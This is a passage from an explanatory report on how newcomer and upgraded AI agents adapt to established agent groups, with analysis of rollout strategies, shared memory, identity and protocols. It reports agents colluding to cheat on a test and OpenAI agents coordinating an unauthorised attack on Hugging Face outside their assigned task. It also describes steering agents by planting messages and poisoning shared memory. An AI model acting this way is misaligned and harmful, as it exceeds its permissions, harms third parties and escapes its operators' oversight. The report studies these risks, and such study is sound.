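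Agents that join after the first conversation may be too late to influence what the group settles on. In sessions where the group agreed on a name, the winning name had come up in the first episode 67% to 84% of the time with several leading models, and 29% to 50% of the time with others. But all the agents were there from the start, so the experiment did not test whether a latecomer could have replaced an early name with a better one.

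### Early and late joiners on Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-like discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026, provides much larger records. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) counted about 185,000 active agents there, though it notes continuing debate about how many accounts are really agents and how much people are involved. Moltbook's agents have many different owners, models and instructions, so the site is closer to a mixed community than the wiki is.

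In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) looked for signs that taking part in a community changes an agent. They converted each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that a program could measure how similar two posts are, and then made three comparisons.

1. They compared the first and second halves of each agent's posts. Agents were as likely to move away from the site's average content as toward it, and the most active agents changed least.
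2. They divided each agent's posts into successive groups of, for example, ten, and checked whether the next group was closer to the posts that had received the most votes than to those that had received the fewest. It was not, and the results looked the same when the researchers shuffled the votes.
3. They took agents that had commented on a post and compared, for example, the twenty posts each wrote before the comment with the twenty it wrote afterwards. The later posts were no closer to the post it had commented on.

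*The Moltbook Files* (2026), by contrast, cites research in which agents shifted their content toward patterns that attracted votes. The studies may disagree because they measured different things. Li, Li and Zhou also had data from only the site's first few weeks, when most agents had little history.

The study also found no lasting elite on Moltbook. It ranked agents each day by how much attention they received from other agents that themselves received attention, and the few at the top changed from day to day. A newcomer therefore did not face a fixed group of influential incumbents, but any influence it gained was unlikely to last.

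The lack of adaptation on Moltbook can be reconciled with the wiki study if agents copy what they can see while they write but carry little of it to their next post. On the wiki, an agent could see the convention on the page each time it wrote, whereas the Moltbook researchers looked for a lasting change across later posts, most of which were about something else. Such a newcomer would fit in immediately wherever it could see examples, but would need to see them again the next time it wrote.

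Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, provide the most direct evidence on late joiners. They analysed 42 Moltbook forums over 18 weeks and counted an agent as a newcomer if it first posted after the fourth week. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, newcomers' first posts had an average similarity of 0.47 to the forum they joined and 0.34 to another forum picked at random. These averages cover 21,849 pairs of newcomers and forums, and first posts were more similar to the forum joined in 41 of the 42 forums.

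The forums' vocabularies grew further apart over time, and posts within some of the smaller, specialised forums became more alike. Yet agents that stayed for at least ten weeks did not grow more similar to one another. Li, Han and colleagues conclude that agents choose forums that already suit them and stay longer when they fit. Agents whose posts were closer to their forum's average remained active for 3.69 weeks, and the others for 3.40 weeks.

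The evidence for this explanation is weaker than it looks, because an agent that copied its surroundings immediately on Moltbook would also seem to have been compatible all along and would show no gradual change afterwards. An agent's first post in a cryptocurrency forum will probably be about cryptocurrency, and the agent may have read the forum first. Newcomers on the wiki also matched their surroundings from their first edit, most likely because they copied what they saw. The researchers found that agents' public profiles explained only 5.6% of the variation in how well agents matched their forums. This argues against a simple match between an agent's stated interests and the forum's topic, but it does not rule out immediate copying. To do that, the researchers could compare posts that the same agent wrote in different forums at about the same time.

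The rewards for fitting in also seem small. The difference in staying time is about two days. Posts closer to their forum's average received more votes, but by the study's estimate, the gap between 0.34 and 0.47 corresponds to a score only about 4% higher. Operators may also decide how long an agent stays active for reasons unrelated to its reception.

Forums with a higher turnover of agents became less uniform, or converged more slowly. New arrivals may have disrupted the local style, or broad forums may have attracted both more newcomers and more varied topics. *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities* (2026) suggests another reason customs on Moltbook may stay shallow. It argues that a word's meaning settles as members accumulate shared memories, but the weights of these agents' models do not change as they interact, so words can remain in use without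 acquiring a fixed local meaning. How much the agents remember by other means is unclear. Li, Li and Zhou list Moltbook as a platform whose agents have memory, but Li, Han and colleagues found no sign of long-term personal memory.

Neither study compares the votes or replies that early and late joiners received at the same stage of their activity, so the penalty for joining Moltbook late is unknown. Such a penalty could come from how agents talk about others. *Do AI Agents Gossip?* (2026) found that once an early reply had agreed with a judgement about an absent party, other agents on Moltbook tended not to challenge the judgement, whereas people more often continued to disagree. One bad first report could therefore hurt a newcomer with no record more than it would in a human forum, though the study did not look at newcomers separately.

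### Fitting in with a harmful practice

The newcomers adapted well by the wiki study's measures. They found active pages, picked up the local terms and wrote messages that later agents could use, but they were also helping one another cheat on a test. They would have scored highly for fitting in, so such a score is a poor measure of whether a new agent is behaving as its developer intended.

In a more harmful incident in July 2026, OpenAI agents used an unauthorised message board to organise an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An independent investigation by the evaluation group METR and the research organisation Redwood, as recounted by Baronchelli, found that the agents had developed rules for identifying themselves, sharing files and managing common resources, and that words such as "HOLD" and "VETO" affected what agents did. Some agents recognised that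 the attack was wrong and outside their assigned task, but joined because helping the group seemed useful. Baronchelli argues that the conventions helped the agents organise the attack but did not cause it.

An agent that writes "R4" because the page does may have no view about it, but these agents joined in despite a judgement that should have stopped them. A newcomer can therefore know that a practice is wrong and still adopt it. The investigation does not show how often this happens, or whether later arrivals were more likely to go along than the agents that started the project.

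Copying also gives outsiders a way to influence newcomers. De Marzo and colleagues point out that someone could have steered the wiki agents without access to their models or instructions, just by leaving a message on a page they were going to read. Coined terms and claimed answers would be easiest to plant, because an agent has few habits of its own that compete with them. In the example above, nine of the first ten uses set the pattern, and a single writer could have supplied all nine.

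When agents on the message board encountered impersonators, some began to sign their messages cryptographically as a precaution against outsiders. A signature can show a newcomer that a message comes from an established member, but the members who planned the attack could have signed their messages too.

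## What the evidence implies for releasing agents one after another

Suppose a company has a large group of agents that all run one version of a model, and it replaces them with a new version a few at a time. Two agents of the same version always work together successfully, but an old agent and a new one succeed only with probability *c*. When a share *x* of the agents are new and pairs form at random, a pair is mixed with probability 2*x*(1 − *x*). The average success rate is therefore

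1 − 2*x*(1 − *x*)(1 − *c*)

A new agent succeeds in a share *x* + (1 − *x*)*c* of its meetings, and an old one in (1 − *x*) + *xc*. The table gives success rates for *c* = 0.6.

| Share of agents that are new | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All meetings** | 93% | 85% | 80% | 85% | 93% |
| **Meetings of new agents** | 64% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 96% |
| **Meetings of old agents** | 96% | 90% | 80% | 70% | 64% |

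The group does worst halfway through the upgrade, although neither version is faulty. An operator that compared the versions when 10% of the agents were new would see the new version score 64% and the old one 96%, and might cancel the upgrade. At 90%, it would see the reverse. A version's score in a mixed group depends on how common it is as well as how good it is, so the operator also needs to compare pairs of new agents with pairs of old ones.

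### Quick and slow switches

If the share of new agents rises steadily from 0 to 100%, the average loss over the upgrade is (1 − *c*)/3, or about 13% of meetings when *c* is 0.6. With 1,000 meetings a day, a 30-day upgrade causes about 4,000 failures, a three-day upgrade causes about 400, and replacing every agent overnight causes none.

A slow switch limits the damage from faults that nobody found beforehand. Suppose a fault spoils every meeting that a new agent attends, and the operator needs five days to notice it and restore the old version. After an overnight switch, 5,000 meetings fail. If only 10% of the agents are new, they attend 19% of meetings, so 950 fail. Even without a fault, a five-day trial at 10% causes 360 failures. If the chance of such a fault is above about 8%, holding the trial and then replacing the rest overnight causes fewer failures on average than switching every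 agent overnight. It also causes far fewer failures than 30 days of steady replacement, because it skips the middle of the upgrade.

A small trial is poor at finding faults that appear only when new agents meet each other. If new agents are 10% of the group, only 1% of all meetings are between two of them. Suppose the group has 1,000 meetings a day and a fault spoils one in a hundred meetings between new agents. The fault would appear about once in ten days during the trial and ten times a day after the full switch. If the operator instead put all the new agents in one team, where they dealt only with each other, the fault would appear about once a day, and there would be no failures between old and new agents because they would not meet. But this trial would not show how the two versions work together, which matters if some old agents will stay.

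Stopping an upgrade partway could also leave a group with no stable convention, if the new agents hold to their habits as firmly as the scripted "committed" agents in *Indirect tipping* did. For some pairs of words, a simulated Llama population containing committed agents could not settle on either word. Even the smallest committed minority made the established word collapse, but no share of committed agents could establish the other one.

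In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) recommend introducing model updates gradually to keep many agents from failing together. They also say regulators may need to require operators of the most important systems to synchronise or desynchronise their updates. The arithmetic gives a reason for each, since synchronised updates avoid pairing updated agents with ones not yet updated, and staggered updates keep one fault from reaching every agent at once.

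They also suggest automatically pausing a system, or returning it to earlier strategies, when its behaviour crosses a set threshold, as stock exchanges halt trading after sharp price moves. An operator can return to an old version only if it has kept that version and the records it used. Where agents have separate owners, usually nobody can order them all to switch overnight.

### Testing a new agent among the old ones

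Agents that each do well alone can still fail together, as Hammond and colleagues showed with two driving models. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on US rules, which have drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, which have them pull over to the left. The two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. The experiment was small and used old models, but its result puts *c* at about 0.23. Halfway through an upgrade from one such version to the other, 39% of meetings would fail.

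As Shi and colleagues recommend, operators should test the actual mixture of models, and they should test it on the agents' actual task. Groups of GPT-5.2 agents broke 96.7% of their announcements in the Diner's Dilemma but 15.3% in the Weakest Link game. Groups of Claude agents broke none in the Weakest Link game but 61.9% in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where one agent must give something up or everyone loses.

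Testing takes a lot of work mainly because there are so many combinations of models. There are 21 ways to fill a group of five from three models, and adding a fourth model raises this to 56. An operator can avoid most of this work by testing only the line-ups it expects to run, including those it will pass through during the upgrade. It still needs many test meetings for each line-up, because even if 100 meetings all succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as 3%.

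Visitor mode resembles the beginning of an upgrade, and resident mode resembles the end. Smith and colleagues describe both as special cases of mixed populations. The halfway point needs its own test because the losses are largest there. They also say that a cooperative agent in such tests should resist uncooperative strategies, keep cooperation stable where possible, and change its habits only for better ones. A newcomer that adopts every local habit would fail that standard, and so would one that adopts none.

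The test should include the incumbents' memories and shared log, because without that history it only measures how the new agent works with unfamiliar partners. But copying the log may expose customers' data to the new model's supplier, and an operator usually can't copy another company's agents. Hammond and colleagues expect that developers may have to coordinate their tests, but that worries about trade secrets could prevent this. They suggest that governments help, for example through their AI safety institutes.

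The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* (September 2026) calls for sandboxes that test how agents behave with other systems. It also proposes using insurance and procurement standards as incentives. For instance, a large customer could refuse to buy a new model until its supplier had published test results from groups that included older models.

In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues wrote that developers tested AI systems in isolation. Some developers may now also test them alongside other agents. Those tests would be most useful to operators if developers named the older models, stated what share of the agents each one made up, and reported what both the older models and the new one earned.

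### Supplying conventions in writing

Many failures between old and new agents come from conventions that could have been written down. For the refund team, a three-sentence guide would be enough to say that amounts are in cents, that the agent that checks an order also writes to the customer, and that "I will take this case" is a promise. If such a guide raised *c* from 0.6 to 0.9, the success rate halfway through an upgrade would rise from 80% to 95%.

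In Hanabi, a written guide helped Claude Fable 5.1 play with a bot that follows an existing community's conventions, but it ruined GPT-5.6 Luna's play with a copy of itself. An operator should therefore test the new agent with the guide before relying on the guide.

Finding out what to write is harder. Nobody told the refund agent to send letters to customers, so the company may not know that it does. The company could place a new agent in a copy of the team, give it only the written instructions, and note where things go wrong. In Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's simulations, duties disappeared over the generations while a prohibition survived, which suggests that a guide should begin with who does what. Someone also has to update the guide, because the agents may change their practice and it would then mislead the next newcomer.

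Guides help less with situations that nobody foresaw. Hammond and colleagues point out that even agents that can communicate freely need to recognise when they have to coordinate and on what. Two cars that meet an ambulance may also have no time to discuss which way to pull over.

### Deciding which side adapts

If agents learn from each other, *c* rises during the upgrade, and a delay is more useful than the first calculation suggests. Suppose the failure rate of mixed pairs halves every week. Keeping the share of new agents at 10% for three weeks would then reduce that rate from 40% to 5%. Even when half the agents are new, only 2.5% of all meetings would fail, instead of 20%.

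An operator cannot count on this. Li and Bowling's speaker changed its language when all its listeners were new, but the payoff gaps between models in Shi and colleagues' games lasted all ten rounds.

Two agents that both adapt can also keep failing to match. Suppose one writes amounts in cents and the other in dollars, and each switches units with a probability of 95% after a mismatch. They match at the next meeting only if exactly one of them switches, which has a probability of 9.5%, so they need between ten and eleven more meetings on average. If only one of them adapts, they have a 95% chance of matching at the next meeting.

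It therefore helps to choose which side will adapt. Teaching incumbents is mostly wasted if the operator will retire them within weeks. But if the new convention is better, a newcomer that adapts will help preserve the worse one, so the operator may do better to change the incumbents' instructions. Incumbents that adapt to any partner are also easier to exploit. Hammond and colleagues warn that agents that learn from one another can enter feedback loops, and suggest that regulators might limit the size and frequency of learning updates in the most important systems.

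### Keeping a mix of models

An operator could also keep several models permanently instead of completing the upgrade. Hammond and colleagues recommend diversity because many agents depend on a few underlying models and so share their faults and security weaknesses.

Using several models can increase the number of failed meetings. Suppose each model stops working on one day in a hundred, and agents on different models otherwise work together perfectly. A group with a single model loses 1% of its meetings on average. A group split equally among four models that fail independently loses about 1.7%, because a mixed pair stops when either model fails. But when only one of the four models fails, 56% of meetings continue, and all four will almost never fail on the same day. The mix is worth having if a complete stop is much worse than several partial ones, or if agents can switch to partners that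 still work.

Diversity does more harm when the models coordinate badly. With *c* at 0.6, four equally common models would fail in 30% of meetings even on days when nothing was broken. Models can also differ in ways that cost their partners money, as when one Qwen agent's missing payment caused groups of Gemini agents to miss their target. The case for diversity is stronger when agents need to make different choices, since copies of the stronger model in the minority game tended to choose the same side.

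### Clearing or keeping shared memory

New agents tend to copy what they read, as on the German wikis. A newcomer can therefore learn the local conventions from an old log, but it can also pick up the habit of using cents after a planned switch to dollars. Clearing the log would prevent both, but would also delete the record of which customers have already been sent a letter. For units, it is better to keep the log and label every amount, because it then does no harm if an agent uses cents or dollars.

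An experiment by Hammond and colleagues gives a reason to keep the original notes and let new agents add to them, rather than have each agent summarise its predecessor's notes. They tested something similar to repeated summarising by having GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly in different styles. At the start, the model could answer about 96% of factual questions about an article correctly from its text, but by the eighth rewrite it could answer fewer than 60%. Newer models writing plain summaries would probably lose less information.

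Keeping every entry makes the log longer and preserves its errors. Hammond and colleagues describe experiments in which false information planted in one agent persisted and spread to others through shared stores of knowledge. If each entry records who wrote it and when, the operator can remove one agent's contributions without deleting the rest.

### Identities and trial periods

A verifiable identity lets established agents connect an agent with its record. Hammond and colleagues recommend unique identifiers because reputation systems depend on them. If anyone can drop an identity with a bad record and return under a new one, established agents have a reason to distrust every newcomer.

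An agent's identity should include its model version, so that incumbents can tell when an update has changed the agent behind a record. But if every update erased the agent's record, its owner might postpone a security fix to protect the agent's reputation. Incumbents could avoid this by keeping separate records for the owner and the model, so that a trusted owner's new agent would start with some of the owner's reputation.

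How to design such identities is still an open question. NCCoE's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a paper from a cybersecurity centre at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), raises the questions of whether the information that identifies an agent should be fixed or depend on the task, and whether an identity should be tied to particular hardware, software or organisations. An agent whose identity lasted for only one task would be a newcomer at every task, unless its record stayed with its owner.

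A trial period can replace a missing track record, but a strict one excludes many good agents. Suppose a newcomer must complete 50 small jobs without a failure. An agent that fails 10% of the time has only a 0.5% chance of passing, but even one that fails 1% of the time has only a 61% chance. A good agent that hasn't yet learned the local conventions, and so succeeds in 64% of its meetings, will almost certainly fail the trial. Counting failures only after the newcomer has had time to learn would be fairer.

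A new agent may also behave well during the trial and badly afterwards. Incumbents can limit the damage by gradually giving it more valuable jobs, although this delays the benefit from honest newcomers. If the incumbents compete with the newcomer, someone else should judge the trial.

### Common protocols and their cost

Several organisations are trying to make it easier for agents to connect. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024, gives agents a common way to use tools, data and applications. Agent2Agent, which Google announced in April 2025 and gave to the Linux Foundation that June, is a standard for messages between agents. Under Agent2Agent, each agent publishes a description of what it can do, so that other agents can find it and give it tasks.

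In December 2025, the Linux Foundation formed the Agentic AI Foundation (2025) with contributions from Anthropic, Block and OpenAI. The foundation took over MCP and AGENTS.md, a format for giving coding agents written instructions, which can include conventions. Nalley (2026), who chairs the foundation's governing board and works for Amazon Web Services, reports in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* that another 97 companies had joined by late February 2026.

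Government work is at an earlier stage. In *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, from February 2026, NIST says it will support standards that industry develops, encourage open-source protocols, and fund or conduct research on the security and identity of agents. It promises guidelines but sets no technical requirements.

After collecting comments on its identity paper, NCCoE dropped the deadline and now reviews comments continuously. The project's page is titled *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, with "SI" ("super intelligence") replacing the paper's "AI". Based on the comments, NIST advised developers to build on existing identity standards, since identity systems have had many of the same problems for decades. In October 2026 it then published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

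A common protocol reduces the work needed to add a new agent. If five kinds of agent each need a separate connection to twenty tools, developers must build 100 connections. With a shared protocol they build 25, one for each kind of agent and one for each tool, and a sixth kind of agent needs one more instead of twenty. Hammond and colleagues argue that minimum standards for interoperability could be crucial in preventing lock-in. They compare the problem to social media, where a new service struggles to attract users even if it has better features.

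These protocols mostly cover interfaces. MCP could let the fourth refund agent read the log, but the agent would not learn from the protocol that "I will take this case" is a promise. So a new agent can meet every technical standard and still coordinate badly.

An early standard can also become hard to replace. According to SD Times' *Linux Foundation forms Agentic AI Foundation*, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all supported MCP when the foundation began, and developers had already built more than 10,000 MCP servers, the programs that make a tool or data source available through the protocol. The first users of a better but incompatible protocol would find almost nothing to connect to.

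This is less of a problem when a convention has a governing body, which can set a date for a new version and ask developers to support both the old and new versions until then. But supporting both costs money, and members with many products built on the old version may resist the change.

I think standards bodies should therefore settle questions early when almost any answer would do, such as how a message specifies its units or protocol version. Being stuck with one of several equally good options does little harm. They have more reason to wait on identity and reputation, where a poor design could exclude honest newcomers for years and where NCCoE was still asking basic questions in 2026.
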